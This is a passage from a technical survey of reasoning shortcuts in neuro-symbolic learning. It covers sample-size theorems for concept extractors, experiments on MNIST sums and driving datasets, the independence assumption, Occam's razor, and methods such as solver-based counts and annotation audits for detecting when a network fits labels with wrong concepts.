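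The *Natarajan dimension* d measures how varied the available extractors are. It is the size of the largest set of images they can shatter. The extractors shatter a set if we can choose two different readings for each image so that, whichever of the two we pick for each image, some available extractor gives exactly those readings.

Each extractor in the class used in He and Li's theorem gives ten different names to ten groups of images. For this class, d is 5. Five images from different groups can have the name options 0 or 1, 2 or 3, 4 or 5, 6 or 7, and 8 or 9, so no two groups receive the same name. A sixth group would need two more names. If groups may share names, d rises to 10. If the network can represent any function of the image, d is infinite and the theorem gives no sample size.

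The factor L^(2k−2)/ε^k dominates the requirement. For ten digits it has these values:

| Digits per input, k | Factor for ε = 0.01 | Factor for ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 3 | 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Halving the tolerated concept risk multiplies the factor by 2^k, and at ε = 0.01 each additional digit multiplies it by 10,000.

For rules that are also 1-unambiguous, Wang and colleagues replace the factor with 1/ε, but their proof holds only when ε is at most 0.0006 for two digits and 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for four. The direct calculation for two-digit sums has no such restriction. It shows that a label risk of 2% limits the concept risk to about 1%, whereas the general theorem requires a label risk of one in a million.

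The theorem concerns label errors, but training minimises a log loss. Some programs save time by adding up the probabilities of only the t most probable concept vectors that fit the label. If the model's most probable concept vector leads to a wrong label, it is at least as probable as each of these t vectors. Their total probability is then at most t/(t + 1), so the log loss on this example is at least log(1 + 1/t), which is 0.69 for t = 1 and 0.22 for t = 4. A small average loss therefore implies few label errors.

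Wang and colleagues use this idea to bound the concept risk for rules that are both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous. Increasing t lowers the training loss, because the model gets credit for more vectors. But it also increases the bound's term for the variety of extractors, so more examples are needed.

### Unknown rules

The same paper considers a learner that is given only a family of possible rules, such as weighted sums of two digits with unknown weights. A perfect fit now requires only that some rule in the family turns the predicted concepts into the right labels.

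The family has to satisfy a stronger condition. Suppose all k parts have the true value i, and the extractor reads some of them as j. For every rule in the family, at least one combination of i and j readings must produce a wrong label. Weighted sums satisfy this condition if at least one weight is nonzero.

Wang and colleagues also give a family that violates it. The true rule is y₁ − y₁² + y₂ − y₂², and the family contains y₁ − y₁² − y₂ + y₂². Both formulas give 0 for every combination of 0s and 1s, so if the data contain only these digits, the labels give no information about which digit is 0 and which is 1.

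They also need to assume that every available extractor reads each value correctly with probability at least r, for some r above 0. This assumption excludes some serious shortcuts. Suppose the true label is the first digit minus the second. A model can read every digit y as 9 − y and reverse the signs of both weights, because −(9 − y₁) + (9 − y₂) = y₁ − y₂. It then predicts every label correctly while misreading every digit, even if all hundred pairs occur. Under the assumption, the concept risk is at most 1/r times the looser bound for known rules. With two digits, a label risk of one in a million limits the concept risk to 0.01/r, or 0.1 if r is 0.1.

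In the experiments, networks were trained to recognise MNIST digits from weighted sums of digit pairs, with unknown weights between 1 and 5. With 4,000 pairs and no annotated digits, DeepProbLog read 96% of the digits correctly. Two other neuro-symbolic systems, NeuroLog and NeurASP, reached 97% and 98%. Ordinary training on digit labels reached 93% with 4,000 images and 96% with 8,000. Since 4,000 pairs contain 8,000 images, the sums were about as good as digit labels for the same number of images, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the sums gave better accuracy with fewer examples. Abductive learning reached 9% after 10,000 pairs, no better than guessing.

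The next table gives digit accuracy for longer sums. The first number in each cell is for training without annotated digits. The second is for networks first trained on 16 annotated digits, which alone gave 58% accuracy. Scallop, another neuro-symbolic system, uses only the t most probable concept vectors.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLog | 97%, 97% | 61%, 97% | too slow to run |
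| Scallop, t = 1 | 97%, 97% | 21%, 97% | 36%, 54% |
| Scallop, t = 4 | 97%, 97% | 53%, 97% | 51%, 78% |
| DeepProbLog, approximate version | 34%, 80% | 24%, 27% | 18%, 26% |

The low scores on longer sums are probably failures of optimisation, not shortcuts, though Wang and colleagues take the decline as confirmation of their theory. If all the digits occur in every position, raising one of them by 1 must always change the predicted label by the same amount. The ten readings must then be equally spaced, which leaves only the correct order and its reverse, and positive weights rule out the reverse. A network that reads only 21% of the digits correctly has therefore not fitted the labels. The effect of 16 annotated digits also suggests an optimisation failure, since they add almost no data but give training a much better starting point.

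With known weights, accuracy stayed above 98% even for sums of ten digits, although the general theorem's factor for k = 10 and ε = 0.02 is about 10³⁵. The theorem has to cover the least informative k-unambiguous rules, and addition is among the most informative.

### Partial-label learning

The theory grew out of *partial-label learning*, in which each input comes with a set of candidate labels and exactly one is correct, such as a photo of one person with a caption that lists three names. The *ambiguity degree* is the highest probability with which any particular wrong label appears in the candidate set next to the correct one. Liu and Dietterich showed in 2014 that learning is possible if this degree is below 1. If it is 0.9, a wrong prediction visibly contradicts the candidate set at least 10% of the time, so the concept risk is at most ten times the rate of contradictions. If two people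 always appear in captions together, the degree is 1 and no number of photos is enough to tell them apart.

If we treat a pair of digits as a single input and all pairs with the right sum as its candidates, the older theory gives no guarantee for addition. The pair (4, 5) has the sum 9, so (3, 6) is always a candidate too, which makes the ambiguity degree 1. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only repeated values. For k copies of a value, they measure how often k copies of a wrong value are among the candidates. When k = 1, this frequency is the ordinary ambiguity degree. For any k and fixed rules, it is below 1 exactly when the rules are k-unambiguous.

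This version also covers rules with random labels. If the degree is γ, k identical misreadings produce a contradiction with probability at least 1 − γ instead of with certainty. The proof of the risk bound still works with R_Y/(1 − γ) in place of R_Y. For two digits and γ = 0.75, this doubles the bound on the concept risk.

Another approach to weak labels uses known frequencies of the hidden values. Suppose 10% of bits are 1 and the label is the exclusive-or of two bits. The label is 1 in 90% of cases if the first bit is 1 but only 10% if it is 0, so the label carries information about that bit. A learner that knows the frequencies can also reject the shortcut that flips every bit, because that shortcut would report 1s in 90% of the images. The labels alone don't reveal the frequencies, because the two bits differ in 18% of pairs whether 10% or 90% of the bits are 1. Wang and colleagues show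 that k-unambiguity and the condition behind this approach can each hold without the other.

### When the premises fail

Addition is k-unambiguous, yet example B has 59 shortcuts. The only pairs in its data are a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, so the digits in a pair are not independent, and the pairs of identical digits that the proof relies on never occur. If the same four digits came in independent pairs, the shortcut from the original table would get the wrong sum for 12 of the 16 ordered pairs.

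Larger datasets can have the same gap. Suppose the data contain every pair of one even and one odd digit, so each digit occurs with five different partners. An extractor can swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. It reads every even digit as one too high and every odd digit as one too low, so it gets every sum right while misreading all ten digits. Neither the frequencies of single digits nor the number of examples would reveal the problem.

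One additional kind of pair is enough to exclude this shortcut. When two digits occur together, their errors must cancel for the sum to be correct. A pair such as 5 + 5 therefore forces the error for 5 to be zero, along with the errors for all digits linked to 5 through a chain of pairs. In example B, adding 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 links all four digits. A pair of different digits can also work. In the even-odd data, 3 + 5 is enough because the shortcut reads both digits as one too low, so the errors don't cancel.

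If pairs of equal parity make up only 0.1% of the data, the even-odd shortcut gets 99.9% of the labels right but misreads every digit. If the digits were independent, the same label accuracy would guarantee that at most 0.05% of the readings are wrong. Dependence between digits helps to explain how DeepProbLog got most of the sums right but only about half of the digits in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A shared extractor could not do this on independent digits, but choosing training examples by their sums makes the digits in a pair dependent.

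He and Li object that k copies of one value often aren't a valid input. For example, an extractor for handwritten formulas has to recognise plus signs as well as digits, but a row of three plus signs can't be evaluated. The objection is correct, and it also affects the independence assumption, because the parts cannot be independent draws if the rules forbid some combinations of values that each occur in the data. The uniqueness test still applies in these cases because it considers only combinations that occur.

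In the formula example, Wang and colleagues can avoid the difficulty by using one extractor for digits and another for operators. Each extractor then needs its own version of the condition. If both digits are 2, the label is the same for addition and multiplication, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. Using only digits from 3 to 9 removes this ambiguity.

Separate extractors, however, create a new problem. Suppose one extractor reads the first digit of a sum and another reads the second, and the data contain only a 1 followed by a 7. If the first extractor reads the 1 as a 7 and the second reads the 7 as a 1, the sum is still 8. The theorem for several extractors excludes such cases by assuming that each extractor's error rate stays below some fixed level under 100%. A small set of annotated images can ensure this.

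Example A fails the condition for several extractors. The car has to stop at a red light whether or not there is a pedestrian, so data in which every light is red contain no information about pedestrians. If the data included all four combinations of light and pedestrian, a separate extractor for each would still learn both concepts. As with the remainder after division by 12, the theorem's condition is stricter because it covers every distribution.

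None of these guarantees applies if a single network processes all the parts together. Marconato and colleagues describe extending the sample-size theorem to broader classes of extractors as an open problem.

### Rules that hide errors in some values

Even when all the premises hold, a network can have a low concept risk and still always misread one value, because the risk is an average over all images. If 1% of the images show a 7, an extractor can misread every 7 and still have a concept risk of 1%. Ordinary classifiers are also often less accurate on some classes than others, usually because those classes have fewer examples. Wang (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, derives a separate risk bound for each value and finds that the rules can also cause differences in accuracy between values. According to *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision*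 (2025), this happens even if all the values are equally common.

The rule that returns the larger of two digits illustrates the effect. Reading every 0 as a 1 gives a wrong label in 1% of pairs, as before. Reading every 9 as an 8 gives a wrong label whenever at least one digit is a 9, which is 19% of pairs. The two digits are equally common, but a learner needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a label that contradicts the first mistake, and only 15 for the second. The rule is k-unambiguous, so enough labels would expose both mistakes.

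The remedies in the 2024 paper use the frequencies of the hidden values as a constraint, either during training or when correcting a finished model's predictions. If 10% of the images show a 0, an extractor that never outputs 0 violates the constraint, even though its label accuracy is 99%. Wang reports improvements of up to 14% over strong existing methods. But correct frequencies do not guarantee correct concepts. An extractor that swaps 0 and 1 outputs every digit equally often and gets only 2% of the labels wrong, but misreads 20% of the images.

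## What makes training favour a shortcut among equally good fits

When two mappings fit the labels equally well, the labels don't change the odds between them. Any preference for one must come from the odds before training or from the way training searches for a fit.

Suppose that all 256 mappings in example A are equally probable before training, so the intended one has a probability of 0.4%. The labels rule out 229 mappings, which raises the intended mapping's probability to about 3.7%, the same as each of the 26 remaining shortcuts. It would reach 95% only if the prior made it 494 times as probable as each shortcut.

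Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some mappings more easily than others. The 3.7% therefore does not predict how often a network will learn the intended concepts. In Gao and Jiang's counting task, picking uniformly at random among the sets of labels that fitted would have produced the correct one about once in 9,216 runs, but training produced it in 3 runs out of 96.

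### How often networks learn shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues measured how often shortcuts occurred on two tasks with complete data, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits. They trained each method with different random seeds until they had 30 models with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted the models that had learned a shortcut.

| Task | Extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
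|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | sees both images together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Both tasks | reads each part separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No whole number of runs out of 30 gives 82.9%, so that entry probably rests on a different number of runs.)

The zeros match the theory. With a shared extractor, the identity is the only valid mapping in both tasks, because flipping all three bits would change their parity. The second row shows that training does not choose uniformly among the valid mappings. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ of them, so a random draw would almost never pick the intended one, yet one DeepProbLog run in 30 did. It probably helps that images of the same digit look alike and networks tend to treat similar images similarly.

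Training can also fail to find a correct solution that exists. Marconato and colleagues trained a shared extractor on only 16 of the hundred digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They chose the training settings by label performance, as a developer without concept annotations would have to. Over ten runs of each method, the average label F1 was 85% for DeepProbLog, 99% for the Semantic Loss and 98% for Logic Tensor Networks, but the average concept F1 was at most 0.3% for all three. If even one of a method's ten runs had learned the intended digits, its average concept F1 would have been about 10%, so none of the 30 runs did.

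*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) repeated this task and added others, with ten seeds each. In Kand-Logic, the input is a set of images of coloured shapes, and the label indicates whether they share a pattern, such as the same number of objects of one colour. SDD-OIA is a computer-generated version of the BDD-OIA driving task. *Collapse* is the share of the available concept values that the model never outputs.

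| Task | Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Even and odd digit pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

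On SDD-OIA, the suite also switches to the ambulance's rules from example A, and the label score then fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Most label scores in the table are well below 1, so some concept errors must be ordinary mistakes. Researchers picked these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are in neuro-symbolic systems in general.

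The exclusive-or of two bits gives a cleaner measurement. With a shared extractor, the only shortcut flips both bits. The rule treats 0 and 1 alike, and if the random starting weights do too, then for every run that learns the intended reading, an equally probable run learns the flipped one. We should therefore expect each in half of the runs. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a small network 20 times on this task, using MNIST images of 0 and 1. All 20 runs learned the labels, and 11 of them learned the shortcut. This is close to the expected half, though a sample of 20 is compatible with any true rate between about 32% and 77%.

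The same symmetry limits training in example A, where the rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike. If the network's two outputs also start out alike, training is as likely to find the mapping that swaps the two names as the intended one. It can therefore find the intended mapping in at most half of the runs, regardless of the network's other biases. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues write that predictors have no reason to favour one concept mapping over another during training. This is true of mappings that differ only by such a swap, but the digit results show that it isn't true of valid mappings in general.

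### How an early lead grows

The following calculation, which is a worked derivation rather than a published finding, shows how training can turn a small initial difference into a fixed interpretation of the image. Suppose an image in example A shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the untrained extractor happens to assign a probability of 0.6 to a red light and 0.4 to a pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then P = 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76.

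The network computes each probability p from a score called a *logit*, which equals log(p/(1 − p)). Training raises the log-likelihood by moving each logit in proportion to its gradient. For independent outputs and the label "stop", the gradient for concept i is

∂ log P / ∂ logitᵢ = pᵢ · (1 − P)/P.

The factor (1 − P)/P is 0.24/0.76 = 0.316 for both concepts. The gradients are therefore about 0.189 for the red light and 0.126 for the pedestrian, the same 0.6 to 0.4 ratio as their probabilities. Each step gives the larger update to the concept that is already more probable, even though it is the wrong one.

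If training could adjust these two logits freely in small steps, the red light would have a probability of 0.95 and the pedestrian 0.81 by the time "stop" reached 0.99. The gap between the logits would have grown from 0.81 to 1.46. Learning the label would also have made the concept predictions worse, because the probability of the correct concept vector (0, 1) would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.04, with most of the probability now on (1, 1).

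The same formula would have favoured the pedestrian if the pedestrian had started ahead, because it amplifies an initial lead, whichever concept has it. A real network also uses the same weights for all images, so what it learns on one image depends on the others.

In Example B, the labels may contribute little to the initial lead. If the extractor starts by giving every digit the same probability, a sum label of 5 pushes the reading of an image of 3 equally toward each value from 0 to 5. Small random differences in the starting weights then determine which value gains the initial lead.

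The effect also occurs when the network has one output for each of the four concept vectors instead of separate outputs for the concepts. The gradient for a vector c that fits the label is then p(c) · (1 − P)/P, which is larger for the fitting vector that is already more probable. Van Krieken and colleagues report that Zombori and colleagues (2024) and Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) also found a bias toward certainty during training in such networks.

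### Outputs that cannot express doubt

When several readings fit the labels equally well, a cautious model would divide its probability among them. Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat the concepts as independent given the input, which limits how they can divide it. Independence is attractive because the network needs far fewer probabilities. For the 21 yes/no concepts of BDD-OIA, it needs 21, whereas giving every concept vector its own probability would take about two million.

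van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove exactly what the limit is. A model with independent outputs reaches zero loss only if the concepts it is certain about are enough to guarantee the label by themselves. Logicians call such a partial assignment an *implicant*. Their own example is the rule that a red and a green light are never on together. An independent model can satisfy it completely only by being certain that one particular light is off, although the rule gives no reason to pick either.

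In example A, zero loss on a "stop" image requires (1 − p_red)(1 − p_ped) = 0, so at least one of the two concepts must have probability 1. If p_red = 1, p_ped can take any value, and vice versa. The model therefore can't assign probability 1 to "a red light or a pedestrian is present" while leaving it uncertain which one is.

The 2024 paper also proves that, in many tasks, the outputs with zero loss are disconnected. Suppose an exclusive-or image has two different bits, and the extractor's probabilities of a 1 move from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At some point the two probabilities must be equal, say to q. The correct label then has probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5. The loss must therefore rise from 0 to at least 0.69 along the way, so a network that has learned one reading is unlikely to switch to the other. Example A has no such barrier, because the outputs can move from (1, 0) through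 (1, 1) to (0, 1) while the loss stays at zero. But once the loss is zero, the labels provide no gradient to move the outputs along this path.

In the 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues apply the result to mixtures of valid mappings. An independent model can represent a mixture of mappings only if, for each situation, the vectors they produce are exactly those that complete an implicant. In example A, the valid mappings together send a pedestrian-only image to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Fixing one concept at 1 covers only two of these vectors, so no independent model can give all three a positive probability and still fit the label.

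They also tested whether more flexible networks do better. A *joint* network has one output for each concept vector. An *autoregressive* network predicts the first concept, then the second given the first. One training objective was the likelihood. The other, "Uniform-KL", trains the network to give equal probability to all concept vectors that fit the label. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column is for Traffic Lights MNIST, in which the label indicates whether two images of 0 or 1 both show a 1. This task has no shortcuts for a shared extractor.

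| Network | Objective | Exclusive-or: concept accuracy | Exclusive-or: calibration error | Traffic Lights: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | likelihood | 45.0% | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Joint | likelihood | 53.6% | 45.0% | 69.3% |
| Autoregressive | likelihood | 45.0% | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Joint | uniform | 45.6% | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Autoregressive | uniform | 51.0% | 10.2% | 88.8% |

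Label accuracy was above 99.7% in every row. The 45.0% average has a standard deviation of 51 percentage points because some runs read nearly every bit correctly and the others almost none. The autoregressive network can represent uncertainty, but with the likelihood objective it settled on one reading, just as the independent network did. Removing the independence assumption therefore isn't enough, and the objective must also reward dividing probability evenly. But on Traffic Lights, where the labels do determine the concepts, the uniform objective lowered the autoregressive network's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%.

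Faronius and Dos Martires used the Traffic Lights task to argue that independence is harmless in typical tasks, and the independent network does read nearly every digit correctly there, far more than the joint network does. van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task has no shortcuts. The label for two 1s reveals both digits, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like and then work out the 0s from the mixed pairs. The two sides' results are compatible. The exclusive-or shortcut comes from the rule, not from independence, but independence prevents a model from showing that two readings fit equally well.

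Independence is also a problem when the image does not determine the concepts. Suppose a lorry blocks the view and the traffic ahead has stopped, either for a red light or for a pedestrian. The correct belief then makes the two concepts dependent, which independent outputs cannot represent.

### Whether networks prefer to merge concepts

A network could fit example A by reporting (1, 1) whenever the car must stop. It then has to distinguish only two situations instead of four, which may be easier to learn. But many valid mappings would merge situations even if training did not favour merging. Of the 27 valid mappings, 21 give the same output for at least two of the three "stop" situations. For the parity of three bits, more than 99% of the valid mappings merge at least two of the eight inputs.

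He and Li's odd-or-even network is better evidence, since it used almost only two of the ten digit names. A valid mapping chosen at random would use between six and seven names on average, and the chance of it using only two is 1 in 390,625. Their networks for remainders after division by 3 and by 4 also used the fewest names that could fit the labels.

The way training starts could explain this without any preference for simple mappings. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so one name is likely to be slightly ahead for all the even digits. If that lead grows as in the calculation above, the network ends up giving all of them that name. This explanation is plausible, but the published results don't test it.

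The benchmark results are mixed on whether training favours merging concepts. DeepProbLog's collapse scores are high on all three tasks, and on BDD-OIA Marconato and colleagues found that, for some labels, it mapped every intended concept vector to a single one. Logic Tensor Networks, however, had a collapse of 0.00 on Kand-Logic with a concept F1 of only 0.35, so concepts can be poor without merging. In the exclusive-or task with a shared extractor, a preference for merging can't account for the 11 shortcuts, because merging would make the predicted labels wrong and the shortcut is exactly as simple as the intended reading.

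### When a shortcut fits better

If the labels are clean and the network can represent the intended concepts, no shortcut can achieve a higher likelihood than those concepts. With a small sample, more mappings can match that likelihood, but none can exceed it. If either condition fails, the likelihood can favour wrong concepts.

Suppose the sample in example B also contains a single 5 + 5, and someone has mistyped its label as 12 instead of 10. The original shortcut reads 5 as 6, so it fits this label and all the others. The intended reading does not fit this label, so this one typing error is enough to make training that minimises label errors prefer the shortcut.

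Larger samples reduce the effect of isolated labelling errors but not of systematic ones. Suppose annotators label 60% of the pedestrian-only images in example A "go", perhaps because the person is standing on the pavement. The intended concepts then disagree with the annotators on 60% of these images, while an extractor that ignores the pedestrian disagrees on only 40%. Under the log loss, the best extractor gives "stop" a probability of 0.4 on these images, so it can give the correct vector at most 0.4, however large the sample. Noise can't make one of two mappings fit better than the other if both are valid for the correct labels, because they give every label the same probability, whether it is right or wrong.

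Limited networks matter more in practice. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues compared two versions of DeepProbLog, averaging the scores over ten runs. They trained one on labels alone. For the other, they first trained the extractor on all the concept annotations and then froze it.

| Training of the extractor | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Concepts only, then frozen | 64.8% | 60.3% |
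| Labels and concepts | 68.2% | 60.5% |

The extractor with much worse concepts predicts the labels better, so a developer who chooses between these models by label score will choose the one with the worst concepts. Faulty annotations explain part of the difference. In many images where a left turn is possible, the annotators marked the concepts needed to derive it as absent, so a network that reproduces the annotations gets the label wrong.

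Even a small advantage in accuracy adds up over many images. Suppose the intended extractor gets 96% of the labels right and a shortcut gets 98%, and each model gives its predicted label a probability equal to its accuracy. Each image then adds 0.07 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in the shortcut's favour. After 100 images, the likelihood ratio is typically about 1,100 to 1, enough to overturn the prior preference of 494 to 1 that example A required.

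### Occam's razor

People often cite statistical learning theory to justify a preference for the simplest of several mappings that fit equally well, on the assumption that it is the intended one. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) examines what kind of preference for simplicity the theory supports. The theory's guarantees concern a *hypothesis class*, the set of classifiers from which a learner may choose. A class is simple if it has a low *VC dimension*, the counterpart of the Natarajan dimension for yes/no classifiers. The lower this dimension, the fewer examples are needed to ensure that the classifier with the fewest training errors is close to the best in its class.

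The argument is a reason to use simple classes to get low predictive risk, but not to prefer simple individual classifiers, since a small class of very complicated ones has the same guarantee. Sterkenburg agrees with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that no general argument shows that the simpler of two classifiers with equal training error will be more accurate on new data. Even such an argument would not help to choose between valid mappings, because their label risk on new data is equal.

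Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a hypothesis. In example A, if we exchange the words "red light" and "pedestrian" in a description of the intended extractor, we get an equally long description of the extractor that swaps the two concepts. A measure of simplicity that treats the two names alike therefore gives both extractors the same score.

Sterkenburg discusses a related objection from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who wants Occam's razor to help select the true theory, whereas arguments from risk concern passive prediction. Kelly adds that people act on their beliefs, and that their actions can change the distribution the data came from. Sterkenburg accepts these points but regards them as concerns about the scope of learning theory. Both concerns apply to shortcuts, because a model can achieve the predictive goal of low label risk without learning the true concepts,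 and moving the extractor to an ambulance changes the conditions under which its predictions were good.

Restricting the class can still help if the restriction reflects something true about the problem. Sterkenburg concludes that prior knowledge limits how far one should push toward simplicity, because a class that is too small may contain no good classifier. A shared extractor for digits is a good restriction. It makes the class much smaller but keeps the intended mapping, because a 4 means the same on the left as on the right.

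When a class excludes the correct answer, its best member usually makes more errors, which is a sign that the class is too small, but with shortcuts this sign can be missing. In example A, a class that contains only the shortcut from the original table is as simple as one that contains only the intended mapping. Both have a label risk of 0 and the same guarantee, so a developer who has excluded the intended concepts by mistake will see no increase in label error.

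## How a shortcut can be detected, and what extra information removes it

Label error does not reveal a shortcut, so a developer has to look for other evidence. Before training, a program can search the task for valid mappings other than the identity. After training, the developer can compare the model's concepts with annotations, with the concepts of other networks, or with what a new task requires.

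### Checking a task before training

Listing every mapping is feasible only for very small tasks. Three yes/no concepts allow about 16.8 million mappings, and five allow about 10⁴⁸. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore included a counting program, countrss, in their benchmark suite. It represents a mapping as a table of 0s and 1s showing which predicted value each intended value maps to. It then builds a logical formula that a table satisfies only if the rules give the right label on every combination in the data. Each solution of the formula is a valid mapping, and existing programs called model counters can count the solutions without listing them. For larger tasks, countrss can estimate the number with an approximate counter.

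The demonstration uses the "and" and the exclusive-or of three bits. With all eight combinations in the data, countrss finds 6 mappings for "and" and 24 for exclusive-or. With only one example, it finds 192 for exclusive-or, and for "and" it finds 48 if the example's label is 1 or 336 if it is 0. The paper calls all of these mappings shortcuts, but each total includes the intended mapping, so with complete data there are 5 shortcuts for "and" and 23 for exclusive-or.

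These counts assume a restricted extractor. They match a count by hand in which every predicted bit depends on a different intended bit, and either copies it, flips it or ignores it. That leaves 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. Other assumptions about the extractor give very different numbers of valid mappings:

| Extractor | "And" of three bits | Exclusive-or of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 823,543 | 65,536 |
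| Each output depends on one bit, in any order | 6 | 24 |
| Each output depends on the bit in its own position | 1 | 4 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that exclusive-or is the more ambiguous of the two, but with an unrestricted extractor the other is more ambiguous. In example A, the restriction used for the published counts would leave only the identity and the mapping that swaps the two names, so the count would miss the shortcut from the original table, whose red-light output depends on both objects. A developer therefore has to choose a restriction that the actual network satisfies.

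*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura et al., 2026) uses a general-purpose solver to search for shortcuts. The developer lists the network's outputs, the concept names and the conditions that the labels impose, then forbids the intended mapping from outputs to concepts. Any other mapping the solver finds that meets all the conditions is a shortcut. If the solver proves that no such mapping exists, the labels determine the concepts within the class of mappings searched.

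They also study a simpler *swap test*. A task passes if swapping two concept names in a valid mapping always makes some label wrong. With ten digits, the intended mapping has only 45 possible swaps, and any swap that leaves all labels correct proves that a shortcut exists. If the intended mapping is the only valid one, the task must pass.

However, passing does not show that the intended mapping is the only one. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three groups of images, which should be named 0, 1 and 2. The labels require the second name to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting 0 as the number after 2. Exchanging any two of the intended names breaks a condition, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all meet both conditions.

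The even-and-odd digit benchmark, MNIST-EvenOdd, has the same weakness. Its even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and its odd pairs are 1 + 5, 1 + 9, 3 + 7 and 3 + 9. Swapping the names of any two digits changes at least one of these sums. But if a model reads every digit as the one five places later, wrapping around after 9, then 0 becomes 5, 6 becomes 1, and all eight sums are still correct even though the model misreads every digit.

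### How hard the check is

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. If a task has a shortcut, a single alternative mapping proves it and can be checked quickly, but there may be no similarly short proof that a task has none. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all problems of this kind quickly.

The proof turns a logical formula into a concept task. Each variable becomes two network outputs and two concept names. Assigning the names in the intended order stands for "true", and swapping them stands for "false". The task's conditions always allow the intended mapping, but they allow any other mapping only if the corresponding truth values satisfy the formula. An extra variable that must be false keeps the intended mapping, in which every variable is true, from being a solution. The task therefore has exactly as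 many shortcuts as the formula has solutions. Deciding whether a shortcut exists is as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, and counting shortcuts is as hard as counting solutions, so counting shortcuts is *#P-complete*.

These results concern the hardest cases. The solver took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on each of eight tasks from the benchmark suite. The table gives the number of shortcuts the solver found, up to a limit of 10,000.

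| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts if names may be shared | Shortcuts if all names differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (equations) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| CLE4EVR (objects in 3D scenes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
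| Kand-Logic, reduced | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |

The count of 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd is easy to verify. The sums link all the even digits, so choosing a reading for 0 fixes the readings of the other four, and six choices keep every reading between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six options, which gives 36 valid mappings, including the intended one. Although this number is small, none of the 30 networks that Marconato and colleagues trained on this task learned the intended digits.

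The last four rows are much less informative because Takemura and colleagues replaced the training data for these tasks with two to eight artificial examples. They also reduced Kand-Logic from 18 concepts to 8. More examples can only remove valid mappings, so a count of zero on the artificial examples would have guaranteed zero on the full data. A large count gives no such guarantee, because the real driving data may exclude many or all of the mappings found.

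Both programs also take the support as input, but a developer who has only labels may not know which concept combinations produced them. If the developer leaves out combinations that do occur, the check may report shortcuts that the data rule out. Adding combinations that never occur is worse, because the check may then report no shortcuts when there are some. If someone checked example B assuming that all hundred digit pairs occur, the program would find only the identity, although the real data allow 59 shortcuts.

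### Testing the concepts of a trained model

The most direct test is to annotate the concepts in some randomly chosen images and compare them with the model's output. If a model gets one or more concepts wrong in at least 5% of images, the probability that it makes no mistakes on 59 random images is at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. An audit of 59 images that finds no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the model makes mistakes on fewer than 5% of images. Allowing one error raises the required number to 93 images. Every concept in each image must be checked, so 59 images from BDD-OIA, which has 21 concepts, require 1,239 judgements.

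The audit works for any extractor and any rules, but it can miss errors on rare combinations. Suppose 1% of the images in example A show a pedestrian and no red light, and the model misreads all of these and nothing else. A random sample of 59 images has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The auditor can improve the odds by skipping "go" images, since a model that gets their labels right must also get their concepts right. If half the images are labelled "stop", a random sample of 59 "stop" images has a 30% chance of containing none of the misread ones. To check pedestrians properly, the auditor has to deliberately collect images of them.

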